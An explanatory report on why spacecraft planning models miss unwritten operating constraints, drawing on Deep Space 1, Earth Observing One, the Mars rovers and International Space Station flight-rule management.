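# Unwritten operating constraints missing from spacecraft planning models

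## What does a spacecraft planner know, and when is its plan valid?

Spacecraft run on command sequences, which are timed lists of commands. On most missions, engineers on the ground write these lists with the help of software, and on a few, some of that software runs on the spacecraft. A planner is software that chooses and times activities to reach given goals within constraints. It works from a planning model, a formal description of the mission's activities, states, resources and constraints. Operators also follow limits that are not in the model, such as a habit from an earlier mission, a lesson one engineer remembers from a past problem, or a condition that managers attached when they relaxed a rule. A planner cannot account for a limit that its model lacks, so it can return a plan that passes every check but that an experienced operator would refuse to send.

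Remote Agent, the first planner to run on a spacecraft, flew on Deep Space 1, a NASA technology mission. In mid-1997 its developers designed a six-day flight test that switched the spacecraft's camera off three times, and they used it in integration and testing until the beginning of March 1999. Then, as Nayak, Bernard and colleagues recount in *Validating the DS1 Remote Agent Experiment*, the project told them that it did not want the camera off at all, because of concerns about thermal effects. The developers wrote a two-day test instead and simulated a stuck camera switch throughout, so that Remote Agent could not turn the camera off whatever it planned.

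Nayak and colleagues call this a new operations constraint. They do not say whether an engineer had worried about it for years or only since that spring, so it is not a clear example of an unwritten rule. It still fits the pattern that matters here, because the objection came from the people responsible for the spacecraft and not from a failed test.

### How a planner builds a plan

A planning problem consists of an initial state, a goal and a model. Most of the model is made up of activity definitions, each of which lists what must be true before the activity can start (its preconditions) and what will be true afterwards (its effects). *Eliciting Planning Information from Subject Matter Experts* (Bonasso and Boddy, 2010) gives a small example for the International Space Station, in which a spacewalking astronaut unbolts an external light and stows it in a bag. The activity takes 12 minutes.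 The astronaut must be in the same place as the light and have the bag and a power grip tool. Afterwards, the light is in the bag.

The planner uses only the information in the definition. The definition doesn't include temperature, so the planner would produce the same plan even if the light were too hot to handle. The planner is good at chaining such definitions together. If the astronaut is not yet at the light, it looks for another activity that would get her there, such as travelling along a handrail or riding on the station's robotic arm.

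Spacecraft planning models must represent more than this, mainly resources and timing. Earth Observing One, a NASA satellite launched in 2000, had planners both on the ground and on board from 2004. *Challenges in Representing and reasoning with spacecraft operations constraints* (Chien, Tran and colleagues, 2009) describes its planning model in detail. The data recorder has limits on the number of files and on their total size, and deleting files after a downlink frees both. An instrument cover must be closed for a dark calibration and open for a science image. Another cover must open a fixed interval before the image begins. Two imaging sequences may never overlap.

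The onboard planner on that satellite starts from a schedule that contains conflicts and repairs them one at a time until none remain. When two groups of images clash, for example, it drops the one with lower priority. The planner only counts something as a conflict if it violates a constraint in the model, so it can stop with a schedule that breaks a limit missing from the model.

A planner on the ground can consider much more than one onboard. The Earth Observing One team generated each week's schedule on the ground three to five days before the week began, choosing among hundreds of candidate images, and then refined it several times. The onboard planner, which had a small share of a 12 MHz processor, looked eight hours ahead and considered a few new groups of images to insert or swap. People also had time to look at the ground schedule. Chien and colleagues add that space operations discourage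 novel sequences for safety reasons, so most planners in the field assemble plans from repeatable blocks. This probably gives some protection against missing constraints, because a block that has flown many times has already been tested against the limits that apply to it, at least in the circumstances in which it flew.

### Flight rules, and the steps after the plan

A flight rule is a documented, approved limit or decision governing how a spacecraft may be operated. For example, one of Earth Observing One's flight rules set a maximum operating temperature for an instrument. Crewed missions work under thousands of similar formal constraints. In practice, a mission's flight rules are spread across several tools and people, so the planner does not contain all of them.

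*A Retrospective Snapshot of the Planning Processes in MER Operations* (Barrett, Bass and colleagues, 2009) describes how people on the ground planned a day's work for the Mars rovers Spirit and Opportunity after five years on Mars. A planner called MAPGEN helped engineers fit the day's activities within the available power, time and data storage. The engineers then loaded the schedule into a spreadsheet and annotated it by hand to insert commands for issues that MAPGEN did not model. A script turned the annotated schedule into command sequences. A simulation checked the sequences for timing errors and flight rule violations only after the team had combined them all. If it found a violation, the team either edited the sequence or formally waived the rule.

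MAPGEN's plans still needed annotations and housekeeping commands before they could be sent to Mars. As the rovers aged, engineers found ways of coping with each new weakness and added them as further annotations and commands, outside the planner. Barrett and colleagues count this flexibility as a strength, and for a team that reviews everything it surely is. But it also means that the MAPGEN model at any given date was a poor guide to how the rovers were being driven. Anyone who ran the model without the team would have lost the annotations.

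### Valid plans and safe plans

Many space planning systems store the projected value of each state and resource as a timeline. Chien, Johnston and colleagues (2012) survey such systems in *A Generalized Timeline Representation, Services, and Interface for Automating Space Mission Operations* and write that operators use the timelines to verify "the safety and validity of the plan". Using a single check for both, as this wording implies, works only if the model is complete in a particular way.

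Havelund, Groce and colleagues, in *Automated Testing of Planning Models*, describe a deliberately tiny model of a planetary rover that drills, stores the results in a data buffer, transmits them and recharges. The battery starts at 75 units and may not fall below 10. Drilling uses 70 units, transmitting uses 30 and recharging adds 25. They used a model checker, a program that explores a model's possible executions, to find a plan that ended in a transmission. In the plan it produced, the rover transmits before it has drilled anything, because nothing in the model required the buffer to be full first. The plan was an error only "according to our informal requirements", as they put it.

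They added the requirement that the spacecraft have data to transmit and ran the checker again. This time it found no plan, because 75 + 25 − 70 − 30 leaves the battery at 0, below its floor, so they had to raise the starting charge to 85. The checker had enforced the battery floor from the start because someone had written it into the model. It could not enforce the need for data until they added it, although that need is far more obvious to people.

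Call the planning model $M$, and let $M^*$ stand for all the constraints that the real spacecraft and mission impose, whether or not anybody has modelled them. A plan is valid if it satisfies every constraint in $M$. It is safe if it satisfies every constraint in $M^*$. Validity then guarantees safety exactly when every plan that satisfies $M$ also satisfies $M^*$:

$$\{\pi : \pi \text{ satisfies } M\} \subseteq \{\pi : \pi \text{ satisfies } M^*\}$$

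If a valid plan breaks a constraint in $M^*$, the plan is unsafe and the guarantee fails. $M$ must therefore include every constraint in $M^*$ that a plan could break, either explicitly or as a consequence of something else in the model. For example, a model with no activity for switching off the camera needs no rule against switching it off.

Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, give a stricter version that works action by action. Their model $M$ is safe with respect to $M^*$ if, for every state $s$ and action $a$,

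$$pre_M(a) \subseteq s \;\rightarrow\; \big(pre_{M^*}(a) \subseteq s \;\wedge\; a_M(s) = a_{M^*}(s)\big)$$

Here $pre_M(a)$ is the set of preconditions that $M$ gives for $a$, and $a_M(s)$ is the state that $M$ predicts after $a$ is taken in state $s$. The condition means that any action permitted under $M$ is also permitted in reality and leads to the state that $M$ predicts. The guarantee for whole plans follows one step at a time. The first action is permitted in reality and leads to the predicted state, so the second action starts from the right state. The same argument applies to the second action and to each later one until the plan reaches the goal.

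This result carries over to spacecraft only partly. The proof assumes that actions have deterministic effects and that the agent can observe the full state, and neither assumption quite holds in flight. Even the best temperature model in the Earth Observing One planner only roughly matched the real instrument. Juba and colleagues also call a plan safe if it will not fail when it runs, but a command to switch off a camera can succeed and still harm the camera later. Their definition still works for operating rules, as long as someone writes each rule into $M^*$ as a precondition of the actions it governs.

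A model can satisfy the definition by being too strict. In the extreme case, a model that forbids every action is perfectly safe. Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, build a conservative model from records of successful plans. This guarantees that the model's actions are applicable, but the planner sometimes finds no plan where one exists.

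Leaving a feature out of a model altogether has the opposite effect. Sharma, Medikeri and Zhang (2020) argue in *Domain Concretization from Examples* that the model can only become less constrained. The planner keeps every plan it had before and gains some that it should not have. In their example, a robot delivers freshly printed parts to a worker. A person who knows that a part is hot applies coolant before delivering it. The robot's model doesn't include temperature, so the coolant seems unnecessary and the best plan is to hand over the part immediately.

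A planner with a sound model can still fail if it has the wrong facts about the current situation, and this is easy to confuse with a missing constraint. In December 2025 the Perseverance rover made two drives on Mars, of 210 and 246 metres, along routes planned by Anthropic's Claude models. NASA JPL's *NASA’s Perseverance Rover Completes First AI-Planned Drive on Mars* (2026) reports that engineers first ran the commands through a virtual replica of the rover and verified over 500,000 telemetry variables. The rover drivers still changed part of the route. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* explains that ground-level images, which Claude had not seen, gave the drivers a clearer view of sand ripples beside a narrow corridor. This is hard to reconcile with JPL's account, which says the AI used the same imagery as human planners. If Anthropic's version is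 right, the drivers had better information about the ground, and there is no sign that they were applying a rule Claude lacked.

### Who knows the constraint?

A planner has no information about any constraint missing from its model. For anyone trying to repair the model, however, it matters a great deal who knows about the constraint.

Some constraints are known and modelled, like the file limits on Earth Observing One's recorder, and these cause no trouble as long as the model has them right. Others are written down but not modelled. For example, a team may leave an approved flight rule out of the planner because it is hard to express or because another tool checks it later. Even known constraints can be awkward to handle. Earth Observing One's planner could not represent the satellite's pointing and momentum directly, so separate manoeuvre software checked which series of images were feasible.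 That software sometimes rejected image two followed by image three but accepted the series one, two, three. To keep this problem out of the planner's search, the team built feasible groups of images beforehand and let the planner choose among them.

Operators also observe limits that appear in no approved document. These unwritten constraints are the main subject of this report. They affect a plan in the same way as a flight rule that the modellers left out, and much of the evidence about one is relevant to the other. The repair differs, because a careful reader of the documents can find an omitted flight rule but not an unwritten constraint.

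Finally, some constraints are missing because nobody knows enough about the spacecraft or its surroundings, so interviewing the operators would not reveal them. Barrett and colleagues point out that rover drivers cannot know what lies under the surface dust, and that a rover can get stuck by digging a wheel into a hole. In 2009 Spirit drove into a sand trap and never got out.

Constraints move between these groups. By March 1999 somebody certainly had a thermal concern about Deep Space 1's camera, and soon afterwards the Remote Agent team received an explicit instruction about it. Before that, the concern might have been an unread line in a document, one engineer's private worry, or something nobody had thought of.

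An unwritten constraint may still be possible to write down. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi gave the standard account of tacit knowledge in *The Tacit Dimension* (1966), where he starts from the observation that "we can know more than we can tell". His best-known example is that people can pick out a friend's face among thousands but cannot say how they do it. Tacit knowledge in this sense is knowledge that a person uses but has not stated, and may be unable to state fully.

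That definition combines two kinds of knowledge that the sociologist Harry Collins separates in *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010). What he calls relational tacit knowledge is tacit only because of the relationships between people. The expert is keeping it secret, assumes that everyone already knows it, or does not realise that it matters, but any given piece of it could be told. Other knowledge is hard to put into words. Some of it is in the body, like balance on a bicycle, and some belongs to a community and is learned only by taking part, like the sense of how to ride that bicycle in another country's traffic.

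Collins had seen this in practice in the early 1970s, when he studied British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. None managed it from published articles alone. The ones that succeeded had been in contact with people who had already built one, and those people often didn't know which details had made theirs work.

Many unwritten spacecraft constraints look relational. An engineer who thinks the camera should not be switched off can say so as soon as somebody raises the subject. If she repeats the rule at every planning meeting and nobody writes it down, it may not be tacit at all. It is harder when an operator feels that a plan is wrong but cannot yet say why. A question or two might draw out a rule that a modeller could type in, or she may be relying on years of watching that spacecraft rather than on any rule.

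## What do operators know that planning models leave out?

The mission of Spirit and Opportunity, the twin rovers that landed on Mars in January 2004, is a good source of this kind of knowledge. The rovers' team built plans with MAPGEN every working day, and several people who developed or used it later wrote about what it could not do.

### What MAPGEN modelled

For each Martian day, or sol, scientists asked for more observations than the rover had the power and time to make. An engineer called the Tactical Activity Planner used MAPGEN to fit as many as possible into a plan alongside the engineering work. MAPGEN combined two programs. APGEN, a plan editor from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL), simulated the plan to calculate its use of power and other resources, and flagged violations. EUROPA, a planning engine from NASA's Ames Research Center, scheduled activities and enforced the rules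 between them.

Bresina, Jónsson and colleagues, in *Mixed-Initiative Planning in MAPGEN*, describe how EUROPA handled time. It represented every activity or state as something that holds over an interval, such as a camera heater that is on from 8:00 to 8:25. The start and end of each interval were variables, and a typical timing constraint limited the gap between two of them:

$$l \le t_j - t_i \le u$$

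For example, if two measurements of haze must start at least 30 minutes and at most six hours apart, then $l$ is 30 minutes and $u$ is six hours. A computer can quickly check whether any schedule satisfies a network of such constraints.

Some flight rules do not fit this form. For example, the rover could not move its arm while driving, but either activity could come first. MAPGEN picked an order and enforced that order as another constraint, so a finished plan contained many orderings that nobody had asked for. When MAPGEN rejected an activity, the explanation could list hundreds of constraints, and only the developers used it.

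The permanent part of the model held general rules. *MAPGEN*, by Ai-Chang, Bresina and colleagues, gives the example that any drive requires the onboard computer to be on, and contrasts it with a constraint on one activity on one sol, such as finishing the drive to a particular rock before 13:30. Engineers could write the general rules years ahead, but somebody had to supply the specific constraints every day.

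The first version of MAPGEN captured only flight and mission rules, not these daily constraints, according to a 2004 SiliconIndia profile of Kanna Rajan, one of its developers. Scientists then began to pay more attention to how the team commanded the rovers, and asked for a way to record what they intended. The developers built the Constraint Editor, a separate tool in which users could add and change timing constraints between particular observations. The magazine is the only source for this order of events, but Ai-Chang and colleagues list the Constraint Editor as new since a demonstration in 2003.

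### What people did before and after it ran

People had already made most of the important choices by the time MAPGEN ran. In the routine Barrett and colleagues describe, the science team recommended a type of activity for the sol, usually in a PowerPoint presentation. An engineer turned this into a spreadsheet outline with blocks of time and a rough energy total. Scientists filled the blocks with observations, and the team entered the constraints between the observations. MAPGEN then helped produce a schedule, which people annotated, turned into commands and inspected at several meetings.

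The spreadsheet outline made operators' knowledge explicit. At first the team needed up to four hours to plan one sol. Later an engineer could often make an outline in under 15 minutes, and the team could then plan up to three sols in under 45 minutes. The team needed months of operations to learn which features recurred in plans and when they fell relative to the communication passes. It put this knowledge into the spreadsheet rather than MAPGEN, and the MAPGEN step became mostly inspection.

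MAPGEN also had a "plan all" command, which built a whole plan automatically. Its plans included nearly as many observations as possible, but people rarely used it. Bresina and colleagues give two reasons. The Tactical Activity Planner had to defend the plan at an approval meeting, and the automatic plans lacked a structure that a person could easily explain. The plans also often did poorly on criteria that were not in the model. Users preferred to add a few observations at a time and look at the result.

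Those missing criteria included which observations could be cut with the least harm, what pattern of power use was acceptable, and how hard it would be to turn the plan into commands. The developers concluded that encoding all of this was infeasible. Their evidence shows that experienced users could see something wrong with a plan that satisfied every constraint in the model. It is mainly about the quality of plans, so it doesn't show that "plan all" produced dangerous ones.

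### A planner on the rover itself

Perseverance landed in February 2021, and an onboard planner has run its normal operations since October 2023 as part of a system JPL calls Simple Planner. *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2025) reports that the planner had executed 384 plans covering 656 sols by 25 September 2025.

*The Mars 2020 OnBoard Planner* (Gaines, 2025) describes a planner that mainly models time, peak power, battery charge, heating, the rover's sleep, and dependencies between activities. People on the ground supply the details of each activity. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) lists these details, which include the activity's priority, expected duration, power draw, earliest and latest start, and cutoff time, as well as the parts that need heating and any activities that must come first. The planner schedules activities one at a time.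 For each activity, it finds the start times that satisfy every limit, chooses one, and does not revisit the choice.

The planner cannot move a communication window. When an activity is due, it starts a command sequence that people have written, so its model leaves out everything inside that sequence, including how to steer around a rock or where to place the arm. The fault protection that guards the rover against human command errors still operates beneath the planner.

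JPL also limited the planner's freedom in the first phase. Activities could start early or late, or run short or long, but the ground tools added constraints to every plan to keep them in the order people had given them. Connell and colleagues say the limits were a way to build trust and stage the testing. Keeping the order fixed probably also helped when a team had an unstated reason for putting one activity before another. In the second phase, the planner could reorder activities within the constraints that users entered, so a team with such a reason had to state it.

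The record so far is good. Waldram (2025), in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout*, counts 25 anomaly reports connected with the new system, out of 159 for the whole mission since October 2023. Six concerned failed activities, and none forced the team to return to the old way of working. The contributing causes included power models that disagreed and errors in the ground model about which activities could overlap. In those cases the model covered the matter incorrectly rather than leaving it out.

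### Sorting the gaps

People added five kinds of information to these two planners: the day's intentions, workarounds, habits and margins, responses to ageing hardware, and judgement about a particular situation. Most of the examples were written down somewhere but missing from the planner. However, this evidence comes from published accounts, which will under-count rules that nobody ever recorded, because an engineer who describes a rule in a paper has by then written it down.

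Even so, software leaves many written rules unchecked. In *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Mission Systems Engineering*, Hazelrig, Biehl and colleagues (2025) recall that around the time Perseverance landed, automated tools checked about 60 of its roughly 800 flight rules, and teams handled the others largely by hand. These figures describe a checking tool on the ground in 2021, not the onboard planner, and the automated share may well have grown since.

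### The day's intentions

Before the Constraint Editor existed, a scientist's reason for spacing two measurements could reach the plan only through conversation or notes. The reason was easy to state, but the model had no way to represent it. Once the tool existed, the same knowledge became an ordinary constraint if somebody entered it.

MAPGEN accepted only hard limits. A scientist could require three images of the atmosphere to be between 30 minutes and six hours apart, but could not add that the widest spacing was best. She could require a spectrometer reading between 10:00 and 15:00, but could not ask for it to be as near noon as possible. Bresina and colleagues considered this and the tool's poor explanations its two most obvious shortcomings, and began work on a way to express preferences.

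Perseverance's flight software can represent a preferred time for an activity, but the mission has never switched that feature on. Waldram lists it among several capabilities that were not useful enough to operators to justify the work of testing and preparing them. Planning software can therefore have a suitable place for a piece of knowledge and still not receive it. Hazelrig and colleagues found that users already knew what they wanted, and that "the trick is to get them to be upfront about it". Such knowledge is tacit only in Collins's relational sense, because people can state it once somebody asks and gives them somewhere to record it.

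### Workarounds

Engineers knew to add annotations and housekeeping commands to MAPGEN's schedules, although Barrett and colleagues don't list them. The commands were written down, but the reasons for them may not have been. A modeller reading an old spreadsheet could learn that the team always inserted a certain command, but not what would happen without it.

On Perseverance, the arm that handles rock samples takes extra mechanical load each time its heater switches on or off. This can upset the arm's force sensing, trip fault protection or damage hardware. Operators therefore have to force the rover to stay awake across several activities, although the planner normally puts it to sleep whenever that saves energy. Waldram also describes SHERLOC, an instrument that looks for organic material, which tolerates flexible heating badly because its allowed temperature range is so narrow. The team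 had to add both requirements to the new system. Both were written down, the heater problem in a numbered failure report, but they were awkward because they conflicted with the general principle on which the planner worked.

Some workarounds later become part of the tools. If a heated activity had little flexibility in its start time, a small delay in heating could push it past its latest start, and the planner would drop it. Operators could guard against this by hand, but Hazelrig and colleagues call the method tedious and say that training the wider team to apply it consistently would have been a nightmare. The ground software now does it automatically. According to Chien, when a heated activity has less than 15 minutes of flexibility, the software adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier. The helper wakes the rover and warms the hardware in time, but uses some extra energy.

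Planning software can lag behind changes in a mission's rules. At one point the mission again allowed an imaging activity by SuperCam, one of the rover's instruments, to overlap with relay passes, but the automated rule still forbade it. Operators overrode the rule by hand and expected to keep doing so for a month or two, until the software was updated.

Operators can also be unaware of how the planner behaves. The onboard planner's developers built in workarounds that reduce heating margins because of limits in older software and hardware. Users cannot see these workarounds, so the rover sometimes seems to disobey the laws of physics, according to Hazelrig and colleagues. An operator who reviews a plan for hidden dangers therefore doesn't fully know how the planner will carry it out.

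### Habits and margins

Orbiters could relay data for Spirit and Opportunity on two passes in the Martian night and two in the afternoon. The team normally chose afternoon passes because night passes drew heavily on the batteries. It used night passes only rarely, for instance when it needed to clear the rover's memory. Barrett and colleagues present this as normal practice. A flight rule may have required it, but it reads more like a sensible habit with an exception that everybody understood.

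Another limit came from the ground team's work schedule. At first the team lived on Mars time and started work about 40 minutes later each day. Zara Mirmalek's *Making Time on Mars* (2020) is an ethnography of that period and the strain it put on the team. The mission later moved to ordinary weekday shifts, each of which might plan up to three sols, and a rover could then drive and move its arm only once per shift. The rover could have driven every sol, but the team needed to see the results of one drive before planning the next. A model of the rover alone would have missed this constraint, though it was explicit and a modeller could have added it in one line.

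Operators also kept margins above the official limits. A minimum battery level might set the hard limit on energy use, but they preferred to finish the plan with more charge than that. MAPGEN gave them no good way to express this preference. A planner that enforces only the minimum can schedule observations until the battery is almost at that level, and the plan will still be valid. Whether the extra margin counts as a safety constraint depends on why operators want it. If they have seen the battery run lower than predicted, the margin reflects an error in the model.

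On Perseverance, operators know that the power model errs in the other direction. The ground model includes a lot of spare time, so it predicts a lower battery charge than the rover usually has. Hazelrig and colleagues explain that operators get around this by marking some activities as optional, which keeps them out of the ground model's energy total, and letting the onboard planner run them if there is enough power. Chien reports that 96 per cent of optional activities ran successfully over more than 300 sols. Knowing the model's error lets operators do more than it would allow, and the onboard check of actual battery charge keeps the practice reasonably safe.

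A more worrying example from the same talk is that working out how to heat the rover's wheel motors "simplifies greatly when you promise not to blind drive at midnight". In a blind drive, the rover does not use its cameras to check the ground as it goes. Hazelrig and colleagues call such promises "cheat codes" for otherwise difficult problems. Other examples are that most cameras work in daylight, and that nobody uses the instruments on the mast while the arm is placing an instrument.

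These are good engineering decisions, and some of them may well be in the rules. But the developers simplified the system because operators behave in a certain way. A later team that wanted a midnight drive would need heating behaviour that the developers had chosen not to work through. Fault protection might stop the drive before it did any harm. The tests would offer less reassurance than usual, because the test team based its cases on the same expected uses. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes how the test team drew on discussions with operators and converted plans that had already run on Mars.

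### Ageing hardware

A model that is complete at landing becomes incomplete as the rover's condition changes. Barrett and colleagues mention a joint in a rover's arm that froze, and gusts of wind that cleaned the solar panels and gave a rover more power. Each time, the operations team changed how it operated the rovers. The team wrote annotations for new weaknesses, but MAPGEN's model did not include them.

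Wheel problems have led Perseverance's drivers to change how they drive several times. *Robotic Operations During Perseverance's First Extended Mission* (Verma, Maimone and colleagues, 2025) describes three steering faults within four sols in 2023, all while the rover was turning on the spot. In the first two, the wheels had pushed against mostly buried rocks that would not move. The drivers decided to turn on the spot as little as possible and command shorter distances while they were in that terrain. Verma and colleagues call this a change in short-term driving strategy, which does not sound like an approved flight rule. It was temporary, applied to one kind of ground, and set no exact limit on turning. A rule like that could easily stay unwritten if the team were not preparing a conference paper.

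The same faults led to an exact constraint. When a wheel motor stalls, its brake can close while the motor is still turning too fast, which may damage both. Engineers allow each motor five of these events over the whole mission. One steering motor had three within 156 sols, and the team stopped driving until it had found the cause and changed the motor settings. Although the limit is documented, Connell and colleagues list nothing like it among the onboard planner's inputs.

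More recently the team found that the rover was using its wheel brakes far more than its designers had modelled. The brakes have teeth, and the motors can shift slightly while the rover sleeps, so the first movement afterwards may scrape the teeth. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) describes the remedy drivers have used since September 2025. They begin with a small movement in a special mode that holds the motors still while the brakes release, then switch the mode off. Only the first movement after the rover wakes needs this. They would avoid it if a wheel were resting on a rock or the rover were on a steep slope, because the outside force might turn the motor.

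This routine is in a command sequence, below the level at which the onboard planner works, but the planner schedules the rover's naps. In principle, a change to that schedule could change which movement comes first after a nap and so needs the special start. A new operating practice can therefore depend on a planner's schedule even when nobody has changed the planner. Nobody knew of the constraint until the team discovered the extra brake use.

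### Judging the situation

Judging what suits a particular place and moment is the hardest kind of knowledge to classify. The Spirit and Opportunity team archived every observation sequence that had run on Mars, and often made a new one by slightly editing an old one. Many observations had several possible sequences, and the best choice depended on the angle to the target, the time of day, the lighting, the importance of the data and other factors. Barrett and colleagues write that there were too many of these factors to make the choice without human help.

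Operators could name the main circumstances, so their knowledge was not entirely tacit, but they had no rule for combining those circumstances. The archive recorded what people had chosen but, as far as their account shows, not why they rejected the alternatives. Similarly, rover drivers built sequences mostly by hand from earlier sequences and experience, then adapted each one to the hazards around the rover.

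A Perseverance drive in December 2024 shows how operators can combine written facts with judgement. The rover normally measures its progress by tracking features in pictures of the ground, which succeeds 99.83 per cent of the time. Near the crater rim it crossed 75 metres of ground with so few features that the method kept failing, and two drives stopped early. Maimone and colleagues report that for the next drive, the drivers replaced the standard protection against these failures with their own check, which required one successful measurement every 20 metres.

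The operators took the distance from the mechanical specifications, which state that the rover can still free itself after turning its wheels for 20 metres without moving forward. They also judged from experience that the ground in that part of Mars was firm. A modeller could use the documented 20-metre figure, but without the judgement about the ground, the same check might have been reckless.

This kind of judgement can be wrong. A few months earlier, the team had expected an easy climb up a slope called Summerland Trail, because it was only moderately steep and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. The ground turned out to be loose, and the rover slipped so much that many drives ended in faults. If a modeller had asked the drivers for a rule about similar-looking slopes before the climb, they would probably have confidently given a wrong one.

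Human judgement can also be more permissive than software. In spring 2024 Perseverance's automatic navigation, which uses cautious settings, could not find a way through a field of obstacles. For two months people planned the drives, sending the rover only as far as they could see that the ground was safe. Those drives averaged about 43 metres, compared with about 130 for automatic ones, but they got the rover through.

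Ethnographers who watched rover teams describe how people acquire this skill. The sociologist Janet Vertesi studied the Spirit and Opportunity mission from 2006 to 2008. In New Books Network's *Janet Vertesi, Seeing Like a Rover*, the interviewer summarises her view that learning to see like a rover is embodied and social as well as technical. Mazzotti's review of her book, *Seeing Like a Rover*, quotes a team member who told Vertesi that after a while with the team "you kind of learn to see like a Rover". William Clancey's *Working on Mars* (2012) similarly describes scientists who imagine themselves in the rover's place when deciding what to do next.

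The limits this process produces can change from day to day. According to a review of Vertesi's book, reproduced by the Chicago Distribution Center, scientists and engineers had to adjust the balance between risk and investigation every day. That sol's plan might record how close they decided to drive to a ledge, but not how they reached that decision. These studies are better evidence of how a team forms its judgement than of any particular limit that a planner lacked.

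In *Shift Changes, Updates, and the On-Call Architecture in Space Shuttle Mission Control* (2001), Emily Patterson and David Woods report on sixteen handovers between flight controllers during a 1996 shuttle flight. The updates depended heavily on what the incoming controller already knew, and a missing update could leave that person unprepared. Controllers who share years of background can manage with a few words about a valve or a sensor, but someone who builds a planning model from those words lacks that background and may not realise how much the controllers left out.

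## Why do interviews and documents miss these constraints?

An operator's knowledge usually reaches a planning model through an approved document, which one person writes and another later uses to set up the planner. A modeller can also interview the operator directly. Constraints go missing on both routes. The best accounts of how this happens come from crewed missions and from planners on the ground, where people still check a plan before anything acts on it.

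### From experience to an approved rule

Flight controllers for the International Space Station work with many written rules. In *Constraint and Flight Rule Management for Space Mission Operations*, Barreiro, Chachere and colleagues report that a typical six-month period involves 1,000 generic flight rules, 100 flight rules for particular flights, 300 ground rules for building timelines, and 100 constraints on scheduling the crew.

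Many of these rules come from manufacturers' data, hazard reports and engineering analysis. Others come from the experience of controllers and crews, which NASA collects in technical meetings before a flight, in training sessions and in debriefings afterwards. A lesson becomes a rule only if somebody brings it up and drafts the rule. That person then circulates the draft as a Word file for review by safety staff, engineers, managers and international partners. A controller who already avoids some minor hazard out of habit has little reason to start this process.

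Even a rule that is passed on to planners can lose part of its content. One flight rule requires the crew to switch off the station's amateur radios during spacewalks. It cites a hazard report on radio emissions and an analysis showing that the radios could degrade the voice link from Russian spacesuits by up to 47.2 decibels. A separate ground rule requires planners to schedule five minutes for the crew to switch off two named radios. It explains this only with a line about possible frequency interference and a reference to the flight rule. It also applies before "Russian vehicle events", which the flight rule does not mention.

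A modeller who works from the ground rule alone would add a five-minute activity before each spacewalk but might omit the condition that the radios stay off until the spacewalk ends. The planner could then schedule a radio session during the spacewalk. If she works from the flight rule alone, she would include that condition but miss the vehicle events. Barreiro and colleagues report that different groups maintain rules with overlapping content, and that a change to one rule is not always made to the other.

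They also found that the documents generally leave out context, including each party's full reasons for a rule. A planner can enforce a limit without knowing the reason, but people need the reason when the hardware or the mission changes, to tell whether the limit still applies or should cover something else as well.

### From the document to the tool

After NASA approves a rule, controllers read it and configure their planning, analysis and monitoring tools by hand. For a temperature limit, for example, somebody has to look up the right sensor readings and set an alarm, and do it again if the rule changes late. Barreiro and colleagues call the process inefficient and error-prone, though they give no count of the errors.

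ConFRM (Constraint and Flight Rule Management) is a system designed to fix this. It keeps each rule in a central database with its rationale and links to related rules, hazard reports and spacecraft data. When a linked item changes, ConFRM lists the rules that may need to change too. An author can attach a numerical limit or a formal description of an activity, which ConFRM would export directly to the monitoring or planning tools. Reviewers' discussions stay with the rule as comment threads.

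When the team described ConFRM, they had prototyped every feature but had not yet combined them, and they expected to deliver a preliminary version in September 2010. ConFRM would help most with rules that people had written down and then copied incorrectly. Its comment threads might also preserve a reviewer's passing remark about why a limit is so tight, but the planner could not use that remark until somebody turned it into a constraint.

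Orbital Express, a 2007 mission run by the US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, automated much of the copying from procedures into planning models. In the mission, one spacecraft refuelled another in orbit and gave it a new battery and computer. Operators were still changing procedures within hours of the deadline for each day's plan, so the planning team had little time to write models by hand. *Leveraging Multiple Artificial Intelligence Techniques to Improve the Responsiveness in Operations Planning* (Knight, Chouinard and colleagues, 2014) describes a program that read the procedures and generated models for ASPEN, a ground planner from JPL.

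Each procedure was a Word document with an introduction in prose and a table of steps. Each row gave the action, the person or position responsible, the expected response and the duration. The program read each step and worked out its effect on memory, power and communications. It could do this because the procedures followed a style nearly as strict as a programming language. Engineers then tested the model and corrected it by hand where necessary.

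Some commands needed a value that a person had to supply or compute. For these, the program deliberately put an undefined variable in the model, along with text describing the missing value. ASPEN would then reject the model until somebody dealt with the problem. This is a good safeguard because nobody could overlook the missing value.

However, the safeguard covered only the text that the program received. The team copied the table into the program and left out the introduction, because the table held most of the information they needed. Any caution in the introduction would have reached the model only if a modeller had noticed it and added it.

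The flight director estimated that ASPEN halved the daily staff needed for planning and cut planning errors by 35 per cent. Nobody sent a misconfigured command. But Knight and colleagues define a planning error as a mistake by staff about which plans to run that day, so the 35 per cent figure is not evidence about constraints missing from the models.

They also point out that their procedures were unusual. Space station procedures could leave much to the reader's interpretation, and people needed training to follow them. A program that reads such a procedure lacks that training. Language models can handle much looser prose than the Orbital Express program could, but they too are limited to the text and what they already know.

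### When the procedure hides the constraint

Even a certified procedure can be hard to turn into a model, as with the solar arrays on the International Space Station. The station has eight arrays, each on its own rotating joint, and each group of four shares a larger joint. Controllers decide which way the arrays face and whether each joint tracks the sun, stays parked, or has a physical lock engaged. Planning four weeks of operations used to take them about four weeks. Reddy, Ai-Chang and colleagues describe a planner called SACE (Solar Array Constraint Engine) in *Planning and Monitoring Solar Array Operations on the ISS*, and they expected it to cut this time to hours.

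The certified procedure for choosing the joints' modes had about forty lines of if-then-else instructions. A controller chose a provisional mode for one joint, then sometimes changed it after checking the others. Anyone who followed the steps got an acceptable combination, but the steps did not state what made a combination acceptable. A planner needs that rule stated explicitly, because it may consider the joints in a different order. Reddy and colleagues had to extract the rule from the procedure and split it into separate constraints.

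For most limits, the team had a table that rated each pair of joint angles red (unacceptable), yellow (tolerable) or green (good). But Reddy and colleagues write that some constraints they had assumed to be simple tables "turned into complex calculations". They don't say which ones, but their account of shadows on the arrays shows how this can happen.

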